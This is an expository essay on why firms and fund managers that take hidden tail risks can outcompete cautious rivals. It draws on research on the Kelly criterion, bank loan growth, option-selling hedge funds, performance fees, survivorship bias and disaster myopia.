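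The effect of a tenfold gain depends on the firms' starting sizes. If two firms start out equal, the gain leaves the exposed one with 91% of their combined capital. A newcomer that starts at a tenth of an established competitor's size only catches up with the same gain.

A cautious firm with several exposed rivals is in more danger if the rivals' losses are independent than if they are shared. With ten such rivals growing at 8%, the chance that at least one gets tenfold ahead before its first tail loss is 88% if the losses are independent. If the losses are shared, the chance is 19%, the same as for a single rival, because either all ten get that far ahead or none does.

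### Falling behind and staying behind

A cautious firm that is overtaken by an exposed rival may not stay behind. If the rival has ten times as much capital and then loses 90% of it, the two firms are equal again. The cautious firm loses permanently only if some effect of being overtaken persists after the rival's loss.

Scale can help a risky firm drive out rivals before its losses arrive. Suppose a payment system costs 10 a year to run, whatever the number of customers. A firm with sales of 100 spends a tenth of its revenue on the system, and a firm with sales of 1,000 spends a hundredth. This difference may force the smaller firm to close, even if its larger rival later turns out to have taken far too much risk. Customers may not return to the surviving rivals after the loss, either. A depositor can change banks in a day, but a hospital that has built its records around one supplier's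 software will be slow to move, and may stay with that supplier through a bankruptcy.

An exposed firm displaces a cautious rival most completely by acquiring it. The exposed firm can pay with its own shares, whose price reflects a run of good years, and then apply its risky practice to the rival's assets. A later tail loss destroys those assets too. Someone would then have to found a new cautious firm, perhaps in an industry where few people remember how the old one worked.

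A cautious firm can wait longer if it has reserves. Suppose competition forces it to operate at a loss, and its reserves can cover ten years of this. The chance that a given exposed rival suffers a tail loss in that time is only 18%. For an even chance of seeing that loss, the cautious firm would need reserves for about 34 years. Its owners must also be willing to wait, which a family or foundation may accept more easily than investors who compare returns every quarter.

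### Playing for a share of the total

A firm that fears displacement may care more about its share of the industry's capital than about how much it owns. In *The growth of relative wealth and the Kelly criterion*, Lo, Orr and Zhang (2017) ask how an investor who cares about her share of wealth should split her money between two assets when her only rival keeps a fixed split. If the rival follows the Kelly criterion, she should too. If the rival deviates slightly from it, she should deviate in the same direction, but by less, if she starts out richer than the rival, and in the opposite direction if she starts out poorer.

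A poor investor's share of the two investors' total wealth is almost proportional to her own wealth, so maximizing that share is close to maximizing her mean return. A rich investor already has most of the total, so further gains add little to her share, while a large loss would shift much of it to her rival.

The same calculation works for the two firms. The Kelly fraction is 38% of capital in the exposed practice, so a wholly cautious firm is well below it. Suppose a firm faces a wholly cautious rival and wants the highest expected share of their combined capital after one year. Under the condition that Lo and colleagues give, the best fraction to put into the exposed practice is 0.21 divided by the firm's present share, up to a maximum of one. A firm with 90% of the capital should put in 23%, a firm with half should put in 42%, and a firm with less than a fifth should put in everything.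 Small challengers thus have a reason to accept tail risks that a large firm would refuse, even if both understand the odds equally well.

Lo and colleagues find that these comparisons with a rival close to the Kelly fraction also hold over any fixed number of periods. When the number of periods is unlimited, many strategies are equally good, because all that matters is growing faster than the rival in the long run. In their example, a risky asset either doubles or halves, and the best strategy for a fixed number of periods does not approach the Kelly fraction even as that number becomes very large.

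### Winning a single contest

Some competitions have a deadline and one winner. For instance, a firm may need to be larger than its rival when a big customer picks a supplier, and the margin may not matter. Bell and Cover solve such a game in *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (2011, first published in 1980). Two investors each start with one unit of capital and try to finish with more than the other. Before investing, they may exchange their capital for any random amount with an average of at most one. The best strategy is to exchange it for an amount between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely, and then invest that amount in the portfolio with the highest long-run growth rate.

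The gamble protects a player against an opponent who wins narrowly most of the time. If the player kept his one unit, an opponent could accept a 1% chance of losing everything and finish 1% ahead the rest of the time, winning 99 contests in 100. This is essentially the exposed firm's practice. If the player's capital is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, an opponent who finishes with w wins with probability w/2, up to a maximum of one. An opponent whose capital averages one can therefore win at most half the time, however he arranges his risks.

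The choice of portfolio follows from a theorem in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (Bell and Cover, 1988). If S* is the final capital from the growth-maximizing portfolio and S is the final capital from any other, the expected value of S/S* is at most one. Switching to a different portfolio is therefore no better than taking another fair gamble, and the random starting amount already guards against such gambles. Bell and Cover show that the same portfolio is best for many other prizes, including the expected share of total wealth. For that prize, players with equal capital do not need the initial gamble.

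They conclude that there is no essential conflict between good short-term and long-run performance. Garivaltis (2019), in *A Note on Universal Bilinear Portfolios*, likewise says the Kelly rule has very strong short-term competitive properties, subject to the proviso about fair gambles. This proviso is demanding for a firm, because few boards would stake the company's entire capital on a lottery that might leave it with almost nothing. Without the lottery, a firm that follows the growth-maximizing rule will still finish behind a fully exposed rival in 98 years out of 100.

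In Bell and Cover's solution for unequal players, a player with half his rival's capital should take a gamble that leaves him with nothing half the time and otherwise pays from 0 to 4 times his capital, with every amount equally likely. He then wins only a quarter of the contests. When only the ranking counts, a trailing firm has good reason to risk its own survival, so competition can lead cautious firms to expose themselves to ruin.

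### Rewards for the top half

Many rewards depend on rank. Investors choose funds from the top of a performance table, and customers may consider only the three cheapest suppliers. Biologists call the equivalent process *truncation selection*, in which the individuals above some threshold reproduce equally and the others leave no offspring.

In *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, Kolodny and Stern (2017) simulated competition between a safe strategy that always earned 10 and a risky one that earned 10 on average. They held the population size constant and ran most simulations until one strategy had taken over. When the number of offspring was proportional to earnings and the risky strategy was equally likely to earn 5 or 15, the safe strategy had a small advantage, winning 53–56% of the runs.

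The result was very different when only the top half reproduced. When the risky strategy had equal chances of earning 5 and 15, neither strategy had an advantage. But if the risky strategy was more likely to earn its high payoff than its low one, it took over in almost every run. For example, a strategy that earns 12.5 four times in five and nothing otherwise has the same mean and variance as the even gamble, but it beats the safe strategy 80% of the time. Under this rule, the size of its occasional loss makes no difference.

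The exposed practice is an extreme case of this pattern, because it beats the cautious practice in 98% of years. Selecting the top half favoured the safe strategy, however, when the risky one usually did slightly worse and occasionally did much better. Selection also favoured risk less strongly when individuals gambled several times before being selected. For firms, this corresponds to judging performance over a longer period, but the period would have to be very long, because the exposed firm is still more likely than not to be ahead after 34 years.

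Competition can also favour firms that damage their rivals. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power may outlast profit maximisers by giving up some profit to reduce theirs even more. He calls this behaviour spiteful. The firm lowers its own chance of survival, but it is still more likely to survive than its competitors.

An exposed firm could outgrow a cautious rival faster by cutting its prices. Suppose the cuts reduce its own growth in an ordinary year from 8% to 7% and the cautious firm's from 5% to 2%. It then needs 48 years instead of 82 to grow tenfold relative to its rival, and its chance of doing so before a tail loss doubles from 19% to 38%. The calculation assumes that lower profits do not make a tail loss more likely, but a firm with thinner margins may well have less money for maintenance, which would make the strategy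 less attractive.

### When investors withdraw too soon

An investor who recognizes the exposed firm's risk could bet against the firm and wait. In their 1997 article on the limits of arbitrage, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why this often fails. Professional traders who look for mispriced assets mostly invest money for clients who judge them by recent results. If a mispricing gets worse before it disappears, the trader loses money and his clients may leave.

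Suppose a fund has 100 invested in an underpriced asset, and the price falls by another 20%, leaving 80. If disappointed clients withdraw a further 20, the manager has only 60 to invest just when the opportunity is best. He may even have to sell, which pushes the price further from its proper value. Wealth moves slowly between investors with different beliefs even when nobody can withdraw, and withdrawals can remove the better-informed investor long before it has finished moving.

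Tiger Management, Julian Robertson's hedge fund firm, is a well-known example. Robertson refused to follow the rise in technology shares in the late 1990s. His funds did badly while those shares soared, and clients withdrew billions of dollars. On 30 March 2000, about three weeks after the technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked, he announced that he was closing the funds. By October 2002 the index had lost more than three-quarters of its value.

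Robertson was right about technology shares, but his funds' troubles also came from heavy losses on a bet against the Japanese yen in 1998 and on a large holding in US Airways. The case shows that a fund can be right about a danger and still close, but not how often cautious investors close because of their caution.

### What happens to banks that grow fast

Banks offer much better data, because thousands of them have published accounts over many decades. A bank can grow quickly by charging borrowers too little for the risk of default. New loans rarely go bad immediately, so for a few years investors cannot easily tell whether a fast-growing bank is well run or careless.

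In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?* (2016), Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz studied 664 listed American banks between 1972 and 2013, each with assets of at least $2 billion in 2013 dollars. Each year, they divided the banks into four groups by loan growth over the previous three years. Median growth was 10 to 33 percentage points a year higher in the fastest group than in the slowest, depending on the period. These gaps are much wider than the three-point gap between the exposed and cautious firms.

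At first the fastest-growing banks had a higher return on assets than the slowest-growing and set aside less for bad loans. Three years later they had a lower return on assets and were setting aside more. The gap in return on assets was about a fifth of the average bank's return. Over those three years, shares in the fastest group returned 7.4 percentage points a year less than shares in the slowest. The difference fell to 5.4 points when each bank was compared with companies of similar size, valuation and recent share performance, and to 4.3 when it was compared only with other banks. The pattern persisted when Fahlenbrach and colleagues left out recession years. Analysts' forecasts for the fast growers had also been too optimistic.

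Growth in assets other than loans did not predict poor returns, so risky lending is the likely cause. The banks may have misjudged the risk, or loan officers and executives may have had reasons to hide it. Fahlenbrach and colleagues cannot fully separate these explanations.

Their study is about share returns, so it does not directly show whether fast-growing banks fail more often. It also leaves out a bank's return if its shares stop trading before the period ends, so it misses the final losses of some failed banks. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) studied failures directly in *Failing Banks*, using the balance sheets of 37,361 American banks, of which 5,120 failed between 1863 and 2024. A failing bank's assets typically boomed and then shrank in the decade before it failed. In a summary that the ABA Banking Journal (2026) quotes, they call rapid asset growth "a common precursor to failure"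 and say it usually comes from aggressive lending.

Slow growth predicts bank failure in the near future, because a bank close to failure has usually begun to shrink, but fast growth predicts failure further ahead. A study that followed fast-growing banks for only a year or two could easily conclude that growth is safe.

Many failed banks once grew fast, but most fast-growing banks may still survive. Suppose 5% of banks fail within a decade, and half of the failures come from the fastest-growing quarter. Then 10% of the fastest growers fail, three times the rate among the others. The largest effect that Correia and colleagues emphasize is among banks that are already weak. A bank in the worst 5% for both insolvency risk and reliance on expensive funding had more than a 25% chance of failing within three years, 10 to 25 times the average bank's. They also find that depositors and supervisors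 react slowly to published signs of weakness, which gives an exposed bank extra years to take business from its rivals.

The evidence on lending suggests that the race formula needs correcting, because it treats growth and hazard as independent. A bank that grows by accepting worse borrowers also raises its hazard. With 25% growth and a 2% hazard, the exposed firm had a 77% chance of a tenfold relative gain. If growing that fast raises the hazard to 10%, the chance falls to 25%, not much better than the 19% it had with 8% growth.

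Neither study measures how many cautious banks disappeared in the meantime. A slow-growing bank that sells itself to a faster-growing rival leaves Fahlenbrach and colleagues' sample, and Correia and colleagues do not count an ordinary merger as a failure. The data therefore show much more about what happened to banks that lent too freely than about the banks they displaced.

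## How pay rewards hidden tail risk

A loan officer who lends too freely can collect several years of bonuses before the loans go bad. Many other businesses also pay managers each year for that year's results, but the full cost of a practice with a rare catastrophic loss appears only in the year of the loss.

Suppose the exposed firm's owners pay its manager a fifth of any return above the cautious firm's 5%. The bonus is 0.6% of the firm's capital in an ordinary year and nothing after a tail loss, so it averages 0.59% a year. If the manager also had to pay the owners a fifth of any shortfall, he would receive 0.21% a year on average. If the hazard rises to 5%, the exposed firm's mean return falls to 3.1%, below the cautious firm's 5%, but the one-sided bonus still averages 0.57%.

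### Selling insurance against a crash

Investors can easily produce this pattern of returns in financial markets by selling put options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike price, on a later date. If the strike price is well below today's price, the option is *out of the money* and pays only if the asset's price falls sharply. The seller collects a small premium, keeps all of it in most months, and owes a great deal after a crash.

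Selling this kind of insurance can be a respectable business. Reinsurers do it openly and set aside capital for the losses they expect. It can also pay well. *Option Strategies* cites an estimate that selling a pair of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, earned 3.15% a week. The strategy was very volatile, but even after adjusting for that, its return was more than twice the historical return on shares.

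Investors can mistake the premium for skill. In finance, *alpha* is the return a manager earns above fair compensation for the risks taken. In January 2008, the economist Raghuram Rajan wrote in the Financial Times that untalented managers too often justify their pay by creating fake alpha, which he described as "appearing to create excess returns but actually taking on hidden tail risk". In an ordinary year, the exposed firm appears to have an alpha of three percentage points, but almost two of those points only make up for the average cost of tail losses.

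### Capital Decimation Partners

*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) uses an invented hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, to show how good such a record can look. Lo calculated how the fund would have performed at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999.

| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
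| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Final value of $10 million | $272 million | $37 million |

The Sharpe ratio is the return above a safe interest rate, divided by volatility. Investors commonly use it to compare funds, and the invented fund's ratio was about twice the index's.

The fund's only strategy was to sell put options on the S&P 500, with strike prices about 7% below the index and at most three months to expiry. It sold as many as its brokers' deposit requirements allowed. In December 1991, for example, with the index at 387, the fund sold 2,300 contracts with a strike price of 360. By mid-January the index had risen to 419, the options had lost most of their value, and the fund had made $805,000 on its $10 million.

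Those contracts insured about $83 million of shares, more than eight times the fund's capital. If the index had instead fallen about 19% by the time the options expired in March, the fund would have lost everything. The S&P 500 fell about 20% in a single day in October 1987, but no comparable drop occurred in the eight years Lo examined.

Even so, the fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, before gaining 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and ending the year up 87%. Lo says in a note that a real fund would almost certainly have closed after September unless someone had put in a lot of new money. The fund had about $81 million at the end of September, so it made most of its final $272 million in months that a real fund would probably not have reached.

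Victor Niederhoffer, an American trader, ran real funds that sold options of this kind. Losses in Thailand had already weakened the funds when American shares fell about 7% in one day in October 1997, and losses on the options wiped them out. *Option Strategies* quotes a letter to his investors in which he wrote that he had taken risks and been successful for a long time.

An investor who saw a list of Capital Decimation Partners' options would quickly understand its strategy. Lo therefore invented a second fund that holds no options. It trades 500 stocks, buying more of a stock as its price falls and selling as it rises. This looks like ordinary bargain hunting, but with the right amount of borrowing it produces the same gains and losses as selling put options. Regulators have similar difficulty recognizing a fund's strategy. *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016) simulated funds that sold options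 and were all built to look identical on the form that American hedge funds file with their regulator.

### How many good years are enough

Investors who cannot see what a manager is doing must judge him by his results. Suppose his practice has a yearly hazard of h. The chance of n years without a tail loss is then (1 − h)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a clean record rules out only those hazards that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The highest hazard still allowed solves

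(1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − h) = −3.0. Since ln(1 − h) is close to −h when h is small, h is about 3/n.

| Years without a tail loss | Highest yearly hazard still allowed | The approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 148 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The eight-year record of Capital Decimation Partners would therefore be consistent with a yearly hazard of almost one in three. Ruling out the exposed firm's 2% hazard takes about 148 years without a loss. Measuring a hazard takes even longer, and Lo calculates that estimating a yearly risk of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point requires 475 years of data.

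Combining data from firms that use the same practice reaches 148 firm-years sooner, in about ten years with 15 firms. This works only if the firms' losses are independent. If losses hit all the firms together, ten years of data from 15 firms provide no more evidence about the hazard than ten years from one firm, and a hazard of 26% remains possible.

Choosing the best record from a large group makes the problem worse. Lo shows that if the measured Sharpe ratios of 30 unskilled funds differ only by chance, the highest will be 2.04 on average. That is higher than Capital Decimation Partners' 1.94, and it requires no hidden tail risk.

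### Imitating a skilled manager

Dean Foster and Peyton Young concluded in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010) that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using only their past returns.

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young 2007), an earlier version of the article, begins with a man named Oz who raises $100 million for a fund. Like many hedge fund managers, he charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark, here the 4% that Treasury bills pay. He sells 111 options at their fair price of $100,000 each. Every option pays $1 million if a particular event, which has a 10% chance, occurs during the year. He puts the investors' money and the premiums into Treasury bills, so he can cover all 111 payouts. If the event does not happen, the fund makes about 15.5%, but if it does, the investors are left with about $4.5 million in interest.

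Oz has a 59% chance of closing the fund after five years without a crash, and his expected fees over that time exceed $19 million. The type of event that triggers the crash doesn't matter. Foster and Young suggest in their 2007 op-ed, *Hedge Fund Wizards*, that it could be a severe hurricane in Florida.

The same method can imitate any record of steady outperformance. Suppose a manager with capital w wants to beat the benchmark by a factor of x this year. He sells q options that each pay 1 if an unlikely event occurs, at a price of v. To cover them all he needs

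w + qv = q, so q = w/(1 − v).

If he chooses an event for which v = 1 − 1/x, then q = xw. The fund grows by a factor of x if the event does not occur and loses everything if it does. When the price is fair, the fund's chance of survival is 1/x, so its expected value is the same as it would be without the options.

To beat the benchmark by 10% a year, the imitator has to bet against an event that has a 9.1% chance of happening each year. His fund has a 38.6% chance of surviving ten years. Foster and Young compare him with a skilled manager who reliably beats a safe return of 5% by the same margin. Both start with $100 million. By their estimate, the skilled manager earns over $80 million in fees in ten years, and the imitator can expect over $40 million without adding anything to his investors' average return. Until his fund crashes, the imitator also attracts as much new money as the skilled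 manager, because their records are identical.

### Deferred bonuses, stakes and penalties

Many hedge funds have a *high-water mark*, which means the manager earns a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. This has no effect on the imitator, whose fund reaches a new peak every year until it crashes.

Delaying the bonus costs the imitator little, because the potential bonus grows as fast as his chance of receiving it shrinks. Suppose he receives his 20% only after ten years, and only if the fund still exists. If it survives, it will have grown to $352 million and his bonus will be $43.3 million. The working paper gives this amount as the expected bonus, but allowing for the 61% chance of a crash, the expected bonus is about $16.7 million. He can also expect about $24 million in management fees, so his total is still around $40 million. A clawback that recovers every past bonus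 after a crash has much the same effect.

Requiring the manager to put his own money in the fund does not deter him either, if he cares only about his average wealth. His gambles are fairly priced, so his stake earns the benchmark return on average, and he still collects fees from the other investors. He may also be able to cancel the risk to his stake by making opposite trades elsewhere.

A penalty for poor results comes closest to working, but one large enough to keep out the imitator also keeps out the skilled manager. Suppose each manager must deposit $10 million, which he forfeits if the fund crashes. The imitator has a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit and a 38.6% chance of collecting his fees, so he will take part only if the fees exceed about $15.9 million. The skilled manager could have invested the $10 million himself and outperformed the benchmark by 159% over the decade. He gives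 up about $15.9 million by leaving the money on deposit, so he too will take part only if the fees exceed that amount.

All these results assume that the imitator doesn't mind risk. Foster and Young reply that a cautious imitator could start several funds that appear to be separately managed and make independent bets in each. A fraudster may be able to do this, but it is much less realistic for the head of a bank or a factory, who has one job and one reputation. Deferred pay and personal stakes probably deter such people more than the theorem suggests.

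Foster and Young conclude that investors need to see a manager's positions and strategy as well as his returns. Lo's second fund suggests that seeing them may not be enough unless somebody also works out what the positions would lose in a crash.

### A contract that removes the reason to gamble

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, offer a more hopeful answer to a slightly different question. In their model, a manager and her investors gradually learn from her returns how skilled she is, and investors give her more money the more skilled she appears. She can secretly make bets that temporarily improve her reputation without raising her average return.

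With short contracts, a fair bet is worth making for a fund manager if an improvement in her reputation adds more to her future income than an equal setback removes. This is more likely when she is impatient, when good returns are strong evidence of skill, and when her skill still works in a much larger fund. Managers who started well but then disappointed are especially likely to gamble. In a simplified version of the model, Makarov and Plantin let the manager choose any bet, and she sells disaster insurance. She also adds random noise to the premiums so that investors cannot recognize the trade.

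Researchers disagree about which managers are most dangerous. In another theoretical model, *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (2015), star funds expose their investors to tail risk, while funds with poor records struggle to attract money.

Makarov and Plantin propose a long-term contract that removes the incentive to gamble. It defers the manager's pay to dates that depend on her cumulative results, and adjusts the promised amount so that it is never less than she could earn elsewhere. Ordinary bonus deferral uses a fixed delay and lacks this adjustment. They also find that a high-water mark prevents gambling if investors don't add or withdraw money in response to results, but generally fails if they do.

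The contract is designed to change the behaviour of a manager whose skill nobody yet knows, so it does not contradict Foster and Young's result about keeping imitators out. It also relies on time revealing true skill, because gambling affects what investors believe until then. This is reasonable when bets fail every few years. But with a 2% annual hazard, most gamblers would finish a thirty-year career without a loss, and no employer can defer pay for 148 years.

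### What managers kept

Some evidence suggests that real hedge funds sell this kind of insurance. Makarov and Plantin cite Jiang and Kelly (2012), who found that a significant number of hedge funds are exposed to tail risk. Foster and Young cite Agarwal and Naik (2004), who found that the returns of many funds investing in shares resemble those from selling out-of-the-money put options on the S&P 500. One would expect this pattern from fake alpha, but Foster and Young note that it does not prove managers are deliberately pursuing such a strategy.

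Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2020), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, studied nearly 6,000 hedge funds from 1995 to 2016. The average contract set the bonus at 19.0% of profits, but managers received 49.6% of the combined profits as bonuses, or $113.3 billion out of $228.2 billion. In 2008 the funds lost $147.1 billion before fees, but investors still paid $4.4 billion in bonuses.

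These figures are estimates, because funds report their returns after fees. Only part of the gap reflects pay for gains that later disappeared. About half arises because an investor who holds several funds must pay the successful managers in full and gets nothing back from the others. This would happen even if no fund hid a tail risk.

Most of the rest of the gap comes from money leaving funds after losses. Suppose a fund gains 10, pays its manager 2, and then loses 10. Under the high-water mark, investors should owe no further bonus until they recover the loss, but they lose this protection if they withdraw or the manager closes the fund. Ben-David and colleagues attribute 8.4 percentage points of the gap to withdrawals and 5.4 to closures. On average, funds that lost money over their whole lives paid slightly larger bonuses on gains they later lost than funds that made money did.

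Pay may also have rewarded tail risk in banks before the 2008 crisis. Makarov and Plantin quote the Swiss bank UBS's report to shareholders on its losses from subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. UBS concluded that its pay system had not properly distinguished alpha from returns due to cheap funding. Makarov and Plantin also cite Acharya and colleagues, who argue that American banks created tail risk by deliberately keeping the senior slices of securities backed by poor collateral, and that this was an important factor in the crisis.

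UBS's explanation came after the losses and does not show how much a different pay system would have reduced them.

Executives can usually keep cash bonuses if their bank later fails, but those who must hold its shares lose much of their wealth. Even a large shareholding may not make an executive cautious, though, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and creditors or taxpayers bear any further loss.

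Pay can reward tail risk even when no one has bad intentions. Foster and Young point out that investors suffer the same losses whether a manager is deceiving them or himself. An executive who believes his bank is safe collects the same bonuses in ordinary years as one who knows it isn't.

### Good careers in doomed firms

Suppose a large company has 2,000 managers, each running a separate business. Half use the cautious practice and half the exposed one, and their losses are independent. After ten years, about 817 of the exposed managers have had no tail loss, and all of them have outperformed every cautious manager. If the company promotes the best 500, all of them will have used the exposed practice. The result would be the same if the company waited 34 years to promote anyone, which is longer than most managers' careers.

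In the long run, each exposed business grows more slowly than a cautious one, and many may close after their first tail loss. Their managers still keep the bonuses from the good years, and Oz can open another fund under a new name. Cautious managers may lose their clients or their jobs before anyone learns that they were right. Competition among managers can therefore favour a practice even though firms that adopt it would eventually lose out to more cautious competitors.

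This conflict is most serious where owners can judge a manager only by results. Outside finance, they can often see the practice itself. A chemical company, for example, can check whether a plant manager has skipped his inspections without collecting 148 years of accident records, and it can refuse him a bonus before an accident happens.

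## Why ruinous practices return

When a chemical company that skipped inspections closes after an accident, the practice can survive. Other companies may have copied it years earlier, and new ones can adopt it later. A practice can therefore stay common even if it ruins every firm that uses it, much as a fatal disease can persist if it spreads to new hosts quickly enough.

### A model of copying

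The following model is an illustration, with numbers that don't describe any real industry. The number of firms is fixed, and x is the share that use the exposed practice. Each year a fraction h of these firms suffer a tail loss and close, and a new cautious firm replaces each of them. Each cautious firm also looks at one other firm, picked at random. If that firm is exposed, the cautious firm adopts its practice with probability c. The exposed share therefore changes each year by

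c x (1 − x) − h x.

If the copying rate c is greater than the hazard h, the share of exposed firms settles at x = 1 − h/c, where gains and losses are equal. With a hazard of 2% and a copying rate of 10%, the share stays at 80%, even though every exposed firm eventually fails. In an industry of 1,000 firms, 16 of the 800 exposed firms close each year, and 16 of the 200 cautious firms take up the practice.

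The practice does even better if new firms are not all cautious. Suppose each newcomer copies an existing firm picked at random. A share x of the closed firms' replacements are then exposed too, and the yearly change becomes

(c − h) x (1 − x).

This is positive whenever c exceeds h, so the practice takes over the whole industry. In Dutta and Radner's model, by contrast, permanent firms eventually outnumber profit maximizers because the permanent firms never copy them.

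The model leaves out the fear that a closure causes in other firms. Suppose again that newcomers are cautious, and that each closure also leads k other exposed firms to give up the practice. The share of firms using the practice then settles at 1 − h(1 + k)/c. With the same numbers, that share falls to 40% if k is 2, and to zero if k is 4.

If losses are shared, one disaster may close almost every exposed firm. Suppose 1% of the industry is still exposed afterwards. At a copying rate of 10%, the practice takes about 46 years to spread to half the industry, which is close to the average of 50 years between disasters. At a rate of 20%, it takes about 23 years.

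### Learning from survivors

A manager who wants to learn from other firms mostly sees those that are still open. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that this can make risky practices look good even if they are unrelated to performance across all firms. Suppose 100 careful firms each earn 5%, while 100 bold firms have equal chances of earning 25% and losing 15%. Both groups earn 5% on average. If every firm that makes a loss closes, a manager who surveys the remaining firms the next year will find careful firms that earned 5% and bold firms that earned 25%.

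The same thing happens with the exposed practice over a longer period. If a tail loss is ruinous, about half of the exposed firms have closed after 35 years. Those still open have grown nearly 15-fold, compared with 5.5-fold for the cautious firms, so a book about the industry's most successful companies would describe only exposed ones.

Researchers could use statistics to correct for missing failures, but Denrell told Krakovsky (2004) that psychological biases make this harder. One is the habit of judging a decision by its outcome, which Alchian had also noticed. When Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had studied failures, they said no, because they were interested in success.

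Extreme success can be a worse sign of merit than moderate success. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, trace this to luck that reinforces itself. *A normative theory of luck* explains that, in their model, exceptional results tend to come from settings where early luck can overwhelm merit.

Suppose half of all managers are skilled and have a 60% chance of a good year, while the rest have a 40% chance. Half of each group work in businesses where each year's result is independent of the others. The other half work in businesses where the first year's result repeats for a decade, perhaps because early customers attract more customers. A manager with eight good years out of ten must come from the first kind of business, and has a 92% chance of being skilled. A manager with ten good years out of ten almost certainly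 comes from the second kind, and has only a 60% chance of being skilled.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a related effect in a model where skill is independent of risk-taking. The average skill of surviving firms may rise at first but eventually fall. Firms that survive long competition are therefore not necessarily worth copying.

### Copying lucky winners in experiments

In *Imitation and luck*, Offerman and Schotter (2009) tested whether people recognize luck when they copy others. Subjects made a risky decision after looking at what earlier participants, ranked by success, had done with the same problem (Offerman and Schotter, 2007, working paper). One experiment used an individual decision and the other a takeover game. In both, copying the best performer described people's behaviour well, although it was never the best strategy. Subjects who could look at others also appeared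 more willing to take risks than those who couldn't.

The takeover game shows why the best performer can be a bad example to follow. In the usual version, a company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and he accepts any bid that covers it. If a buyer bids 60 and the owner accepts, the company is worth an average of 30 to the owner and 45 to the buyer, who loses 15 on average. The best bid is zero, but a buyer who bids 60 has a 20% chance of making a profit, which can be as high as 30. In a large group, the buyer who earns the most will therefore usually be someone who bid high and was lucky.

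Participants in Van Tilburg and Mahadevan's *When Imitating Successful Others Fails* (2019) chose six times between a certain $1.10 and an even chance of $2 or nothing, so each risky choice cost them 10 cents on average. Before choosing, each of the 96 participants in the first experiment saw the choices and earnings of one supposed earlier player. The most successful of these players had earned $11.10 from five risky choices and one safe one, while the least successful had earned $1.10 from the same choices.

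| Player whose results participants saw | Player's risky choices | Participants' average risky choices |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful | 5 | 2.56 |
| Average | 2 | 1.59 |
| Least successful | 5 | 1.33 |

The top and bottom players differed only in luck, so the result is good evidence that people copy a practice less when they see it fail. It also supports Denrell's concern, because in business the unlucky firms have often disappeared.

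In the second experiment, 98 participants could choose which player to look at. Only 11% picked the least successful player, while 33% picked the most successful and 56% picked the average one. Those who looked at the most successful player made 3.22 risky choices on average, compared with 1.89 in a group that saw nobody. People who like risk may be more curious about winners, which may explain some of that difference. The first experiment avoids this problem because Van Tilburg and Mahadevan assigned the players at random.

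Copying cost little, about 13 cents out of an average of more than $6. Managers have more at stake and can usually investigate further. But Mohlin, Ostling and Wang also found strong evidence outside the laboratory that players of a well-defined game imitate strategies similar to those that had recently succeeded.

### Disaster myopia

Even a failure that everyone saw loses influence over time. Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, define disaster myopia as a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of rare, severe shocks. They attribute it to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can remember examples, so their estimate falls as memories of the last disaster fade. Once the estimate is low enough, they treat it as zero and stop paying attention to the risk.

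Widespread defaults on foreign loans came decades apart, which gave bankers plenty of time to forget them. Of about 800 foreign bond issues sold in the United States during the 1920s, only two had any interruption in payments in that decade. By 1937, 84% of the bonds issued between 1920 and 1930 were at least partly in default. Four decades later, most bankers who remembered those defaults had left banking, and banks were again lending heavily to foreign governments and companies. Citibank's yearly losses on foreign loans averaged 0.29% from 1971 to 1980, compared with 0.70% on domestic loans. When a new debt crisis began in August 1982, the nine largest internationally active American banks had lent, on average, almost half their capital to Mexico and a similar amount to Brazil.

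Bankers also had reasons to think that times had changed. The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial difficulty, had not existed in the early 1930s. Many banks made short-term loans, expecting to be repaid before trouble arrived. Guttentag and Herring point out that this can work for one bank but not for all of them, because a country can rarely repay all its creditors at once.

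Competition makes the problem worse, because a bank that charges extra to build a reserve against a rare shock loses business to banks that ignore the risk. Guttentag and Herring accept that even after a disaster, nobody can prove that lenders underestimated its probability, because that probability is unknown.

Lowering one's estimate of the hazard after quiet years can also be reasonable. A statistician who has seen one tail loss in 50 years might estimate the hazard at 2% a year. After 40 more years without a loss, the same method gives about 1.1%, slightly under the 1.2% below which the exposed practice grows faster in the long run than the cautious one. A firm that relied on this careful estimate could therefore return to the exposed practice even if the true hazard were still 2%.

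In *Neglected Risks*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) model investors who overreact to news. After a run of good news, these investors focus on the outcome it has made more likely and give too little weight to the other. Suppose an investor in the model starts with a 20% estimate of a bad outcome and sees four pieces of good news. Correct updating lowers the estimate to 4%, but giving the bad outcome only a tenth of its proper weight lowers it to 0.4%.

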